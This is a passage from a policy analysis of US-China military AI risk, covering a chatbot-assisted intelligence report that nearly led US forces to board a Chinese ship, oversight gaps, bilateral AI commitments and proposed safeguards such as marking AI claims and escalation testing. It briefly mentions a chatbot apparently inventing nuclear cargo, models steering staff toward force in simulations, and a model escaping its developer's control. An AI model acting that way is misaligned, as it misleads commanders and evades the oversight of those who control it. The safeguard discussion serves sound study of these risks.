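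They complain more broadly that the Pentagon has put experimentation ahead of governance. They criticized Hegseth's acceleration strategy and the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security. They also accused the Pentagon of harassing an American AI company, which they did not name, over its reluctance to allow its products in fully autonomous attacks. All three belong to the opposition, so they also had political reasons to write. They demanded that no intelligence report contain AI-generated errors, particularly a report that might lead to action against a nuclear-armed country. That standard is impossible to meet literally, and people have never written error-free intelligence either. It would be more practical to require a second person to trace the key claim to its source before anyone acts on it, which would probably have grounded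 the aircraft.

Officials have said almost nothing in response. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The lack of a denial only weakly supports the story, since the Pentagon often declines to discuss intelligence. No inspector general appears to have published findings on either case by early December 2026.

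On October 8, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal that would have the secretary of defense create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Such reports might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship if the model was at fault, but they would have done little to prevent the Minab strike, where the weak point was a government database.

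The Pentagon has little capacity for oversight. In 2022 it chose an office to oversee the responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten positions, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A full staff might have written the missing standard for reports that contain AI output, though ten people could not have reviewed 1,000 targets a day.

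At the end of October, the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on how the administration uses AI to inform military operations. Their questions included the rules for retaining AI-related documents, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. An investigation of the ship may depend on those rules, because if nobody kept the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers, an inspector general may never be able to establish whether the software invented the nuclear components or the analyst suggested them.

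## Agreements and safeguards

American forces did not break any agreement with China when they prepared to board the Chinese ship, because none covered what had gone wrong. The two governments have announced commitments on AI three times since 2024, and each also has its own rules. Most of these commitments and rules concern who gives the final order, but in the known cases the trouble usually began earlier, when someone believed something false.

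### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account that Lonergan quotes. The commitment is one sentence in a readout, a government's own summary of a meeting, and neither country signed anything.

The statement addresses the danger that a machine might launch nuclear weapons by itself. Shanahan saw no sign that any nuclear state intended to allow this, so both leaders were ruling out something they already had strong reasons to avoid, which probably made it easy to agree. Each government can still hold the other to the promise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz treats the statement as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding an unintended war.

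The Pentagon went further than the Lima sentence in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" includes warning and analysis, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China would therefore keep its promise even if an AI-written assessment wrongly convinced Xi that an American attack had begun and he ordered a nuclear strike.

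### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That night the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own on Saturday, September 26. The table compares the passages on AI that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both lists.

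| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts agree in substance but use different terms. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), President Trump's preferred term, but Beijing's English text still calls it AI. The difference in wording would matter only if an official had to decide whether a fault in a targeting program that was not superintelligent counted as an "SI incident".

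China's readout of the leaders' meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 statement, but the new sentence does not mention weapons. She also notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Party as well as to international security, so "human control" may partly mean the Party's control.

The US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua lists this agreement separately from the eight outcomes, which include the AI dialogue. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press reporter Huizhong Wu (2026) described Beijing's one-page statement as light on details.

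### What happened in November

The November exchange would not have been the first. Officials had discussed AI at trade talks in New York just before the summit, which China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had also held AI talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

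On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The governments had still not announced a date on November 17, when EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

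Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Reuters reported the remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). By early December, neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the dialogue itself. The presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange or a replacement for it. Nothing public suggests that the two leaders settled how the incident channel would work.

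If Bessent's account is right, the commitment now extends from nuclear weapons to major operations of any kind, but the evidence for this is one official's television interview. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but vaguer, and it includes no promise about military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

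The words "major" and "involved" need defining. A boarding might not count as a major operation. Even if it does, the operation against the Chinese ship met the standard, since people wrote the report with a chatbot's help, planned the boarding and flew the aircraft. The understanding would restrict more in the kind of war James Lacey predicts, in which machines fight the opening battles without human approval.

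### Who would send an alert, and about what

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) could not tell what each side would have to report. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

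The available evidence suggests a dialogue between economic officials about commercial models. The idea came from Bessent's talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first round. Bessent wanted the November talks to cover safety checks on advanced systems before their release, which is a matter for AI companies. He also wanted to discuss human authority over consequential decisions, which could include military ones. China's public summary listed neither topic. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state-run China Economic Net (中国经济网), proposes that the dialogue cover the limits of AI's use, malicious use and the handling of sudden hazards, partly to reduce misjudgment, but does not mention armed forces.

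It is unclear whether military decision support is covered. The phrase "AI incidents" is broad enough to include it, and Washington had originally proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. But officials probably had in mind a model that escapes its developer's control or carries out a large cyberattack.

The Chinese ship incident shows how hard it would be to use the channel for a bad intelligence report. While American officers believed the report, they had no incident to declare. Once they knew it was wrong, using the channel would have meant telling Beijing that armed Americans had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot, which few governments would volunteer. The channel would be more useful after a visible incident, such as a drone firing on a patrol boat, and before the other side had responded.

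Even then, both sides would need to know what an alert meant. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. As a result, one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### The call that Beijing declined

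On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, although the two militaries had a telephone link under an agreement made 15 years earlier. China's defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

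Beijing has often cut military contact to show displeasure, as it did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It also has a more strategic reason for its reluctance to agree to safeguards. According to American officials, their Chinese counterparts compare such measures to giving seat belts to speeding drivers, because the United States may send more ships and aircraft if encounters near China's coast become safer. Beijing could apply the same reasoning to American drones.

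A new channel that depends on a minister picking up the phone would probably fail when the two countries most needed it, whereas a written notice at least arrives. Berkowitz mentions that some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which began in 1963 as a teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington. In 1988 the two superpowers also opened centers that exchanged routine written notices, for example about missile tests. Routine notices would help create the "habit of talking" that Washington and Beijing need, according to the subtitle of Kelly and colleagues' article. Staff who exchange a message every week know whom to contact and notice when the messages stop.

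Beijing may hesitate to cancel talks if the channel stays with economic officials, because those talks also bring it lower tariffs. But trade relations are fragile too. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, and Reuters expected its future to depend on a further meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. A commerce official would also need time to find out what a PLA system had done, and any military explanation would probably have to come from the depleted Central Military Commission.

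Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese patrol boat, and Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident. They expect Washington to blame a malfunction after 95% of accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, because the excuse is easy to make. The message should therefore raise their estimate only to about 40%. Now suppose Washington also grounds every drone of that type for a week, and China can confirm this by radar. If Chinese leaders expect Washington to do that after 95% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, their estimate should rise to about 80%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that negotiators should spend as much time on the actions that accompany an alert as on the communication line used to send it. After the Belgrade bombing, a detailed explanation and an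 apology were not enough to convince Beijing that it was an accident.

### Rules at home

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. These reviews could stop the military from fielding a badly tested weapon that chooses its own targets.

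Decision support falls outside the review because the directive generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons, even when software finds possible targets and points them out to the operator who chooses. Under the directive, an officer who approves 50 names on a machine's list counts as having selected 50 targets. A planning program with no weapon attached is even further outside the review's scope. The House bill that would extend the directive to mission planning could close some of this gap.

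National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024, addressed problems closer to the failures of 2026. Under its accompanying framework, national security agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, and they could not remove the human from the loop in nuclear decisions. Three Democratic senators complained in September 2026 that the Trump administration had revoked the memorandum.

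The rule on intelligence analysis seems to fit the case of the Chinese ship closely, but the analyst could have argued that the report did not rest "solely" on AI, because the chatbot had worked from real intercepts and a real cargo manifest. It is also unclear whether the rule was still in force that spring. Even so, a clear warning at the top of the report would have given readers a reason to ask about the cargo before any aircraft took off.

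Outsiders know much less about Chinese rules than about American ones. The PLA has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by features such as killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. Few militaries would want weapons with those features. Like the American directive, the paper is about weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned of miscalculation and escalation but set no procedure for a headquarters to follow. Horowitz counts 60 countries that support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American-led statement of good practice, but China has not been among them. China does require companies to label AI-generated content on the public internet, so its officials have experience with labeling. Outsiders don't know whether PLA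 intelligence reports carry such labels.

### What a person in the loop needs

Almost all these commitments rely on human involvement, yet people were involved in almost every failure in the accident record. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had time but were working from wrong data. The crew of the Vincennes had very little time to assess their data, which was correct. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target had time and correct data but could not get anyone to stop the strike.

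AI can make each of these problems worse. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might be so used to reliable software that he would leave the judgment to it, and haste makes such automation bias more likely. An officer who glances at the screen and agrees still satisfies a rule that a human must approve. To prevent a mistake, the officer needs evidence that did not pass through the same software, and enough time and authority to refuse.

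### Proposals for safeguards

Several proposals try to supply what a bare promise of human control leaves out.

| Proposal | Failure it could prevent | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems | A rival takes a drone's odd turn for a threat | A false report inside a headquarters |
| Limits on AI in nuclear warning | A model's false alarm reaches leaders as a confirmed attack | Leaders misread a real military movement |
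| Marks on AI-generated intelligence | A chatbot's guess circulates as an ordinary report | A person's old database entry goes unchecked |
| Independent confirmation before force | Forces act on one false claim | Every source shares the same error |
| Testing for escalation | A model steers staff toward force | A leader deliberately chooses war |

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft operated near each other, and the two navies met regularly to discuss violations. The new agreement would give militaries a forum for sharing information about how they deploy autonomous systems.

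Critics often object that agreements on AI cannot be verified, because one government cannot inspect another's software. Lonergan accepts that the September arrangements have no verification or enforcement, but she would judge them as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that rivals use to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. An incidents agreement can be somewhat easier to verify, because it can regulate conduct that the other side sees. A Chinese captain can measure whether an American drone boat stayed 500 meters away without knowing what code it is running. Such an agreement does not help with AI used for decision support, which the other side cannot observe at sea.

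Such agreements also have a less encouraging record with China than with the Soviet Union. The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, and the Hainan collision happened three years later. In August 2022, China cancelled several talks with the United States, including those held under the agreement. Regular meetings may still prevent smaller incidents, but they are easy to suspend when relations worsen.

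Horowitz also suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning. Engineers would have to train a warning model largely on simulated attacks, so a useful limit would forbid either country from raising its nuclear alert based on a model alone and would require people to check two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. American officers did this by habit in 1979 and 1980. China could not inspect an American warning center to confirm that officers still do so, but each country has good reason to follow the rule even if the other cheats, because it protects both from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

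The Pentagon or the PLA could adopt the other safeguards without any agreement, which avoids the problem of verification. The easiest is to mark AI-generated intelligence. But analysts will soon use AI on nearly every report, if only to fix the grammar, and officers will learn to ignore a label that appears on everything. Marking individual claims would be better. A reader would learn much more from "Cargo: nuclear components (chatbot inference, no analyst has checked the source)" than from a notice that the author used AI.

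Independent confirmation goes further by requiring someone to trace the key claim to evidence that the first analyst's software did not produce. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, recommended much the same after the ship incident. Checking takes time, and military officers may object to the delay. In the ship's case, an hour's delay would have done little harm, because a cargo ship making 15 knots moves only 15 nautical miles in that time and a helicopter can still reach it. For a planned air campaign, staff could reserve the check for targets whose newest evidence is more than a year old. If that applied to 100 targets out of 1,000 and each took an hour, five analysts on 12-hour shifts would finish in under two days. Crews under missile attack would need an exemption, and the main difficulty would be preventing commanders from applying it to everything urgent.

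Testing for escalation would mean putting each new model through simulated crises before any headquarters uses it. Drawing on the simulations described earlier, testers should vary the deadline, which seemed to change GPT-5.2's choices sharply. They should also swap the countries' names, reword the briefing, and compare the model's answers with those of experienced officers. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time, but software can run most of these tests in days. Nobody knows how well a model's behavior in an invented crisis predicts its advice in a real one, so a good score should not be a reason to skip the human checks.

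Secrecy limits how much of this the two countries could share, because a list of a model's failures also shows how to fool it. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Shen Yi of Fudan University made a similar point after the ship incident. The two governments could, for instance, compare test methods without sharing the scores. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security, which is one way to begin without involving officials.

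Sun Chenghao argues that leaders most need help judging a strike or malfunction as it happens. If so, the planned military memorandum deserves at least as much attention as the AI dialogue, because the officers who sign it will know more about such incidents than a treasury department does.

Politics in Washington may be a bigger obstacle than any technical one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump spoke against global AI rules in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi. An incident channel or an agreed distance between drones and ships creates no global authority, so supporters can reasonably say that the warning does not apply to these measures. That argument would be harder to make for shared limits on nuclear warning systems, because the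 limits would restrict what the American military may build.
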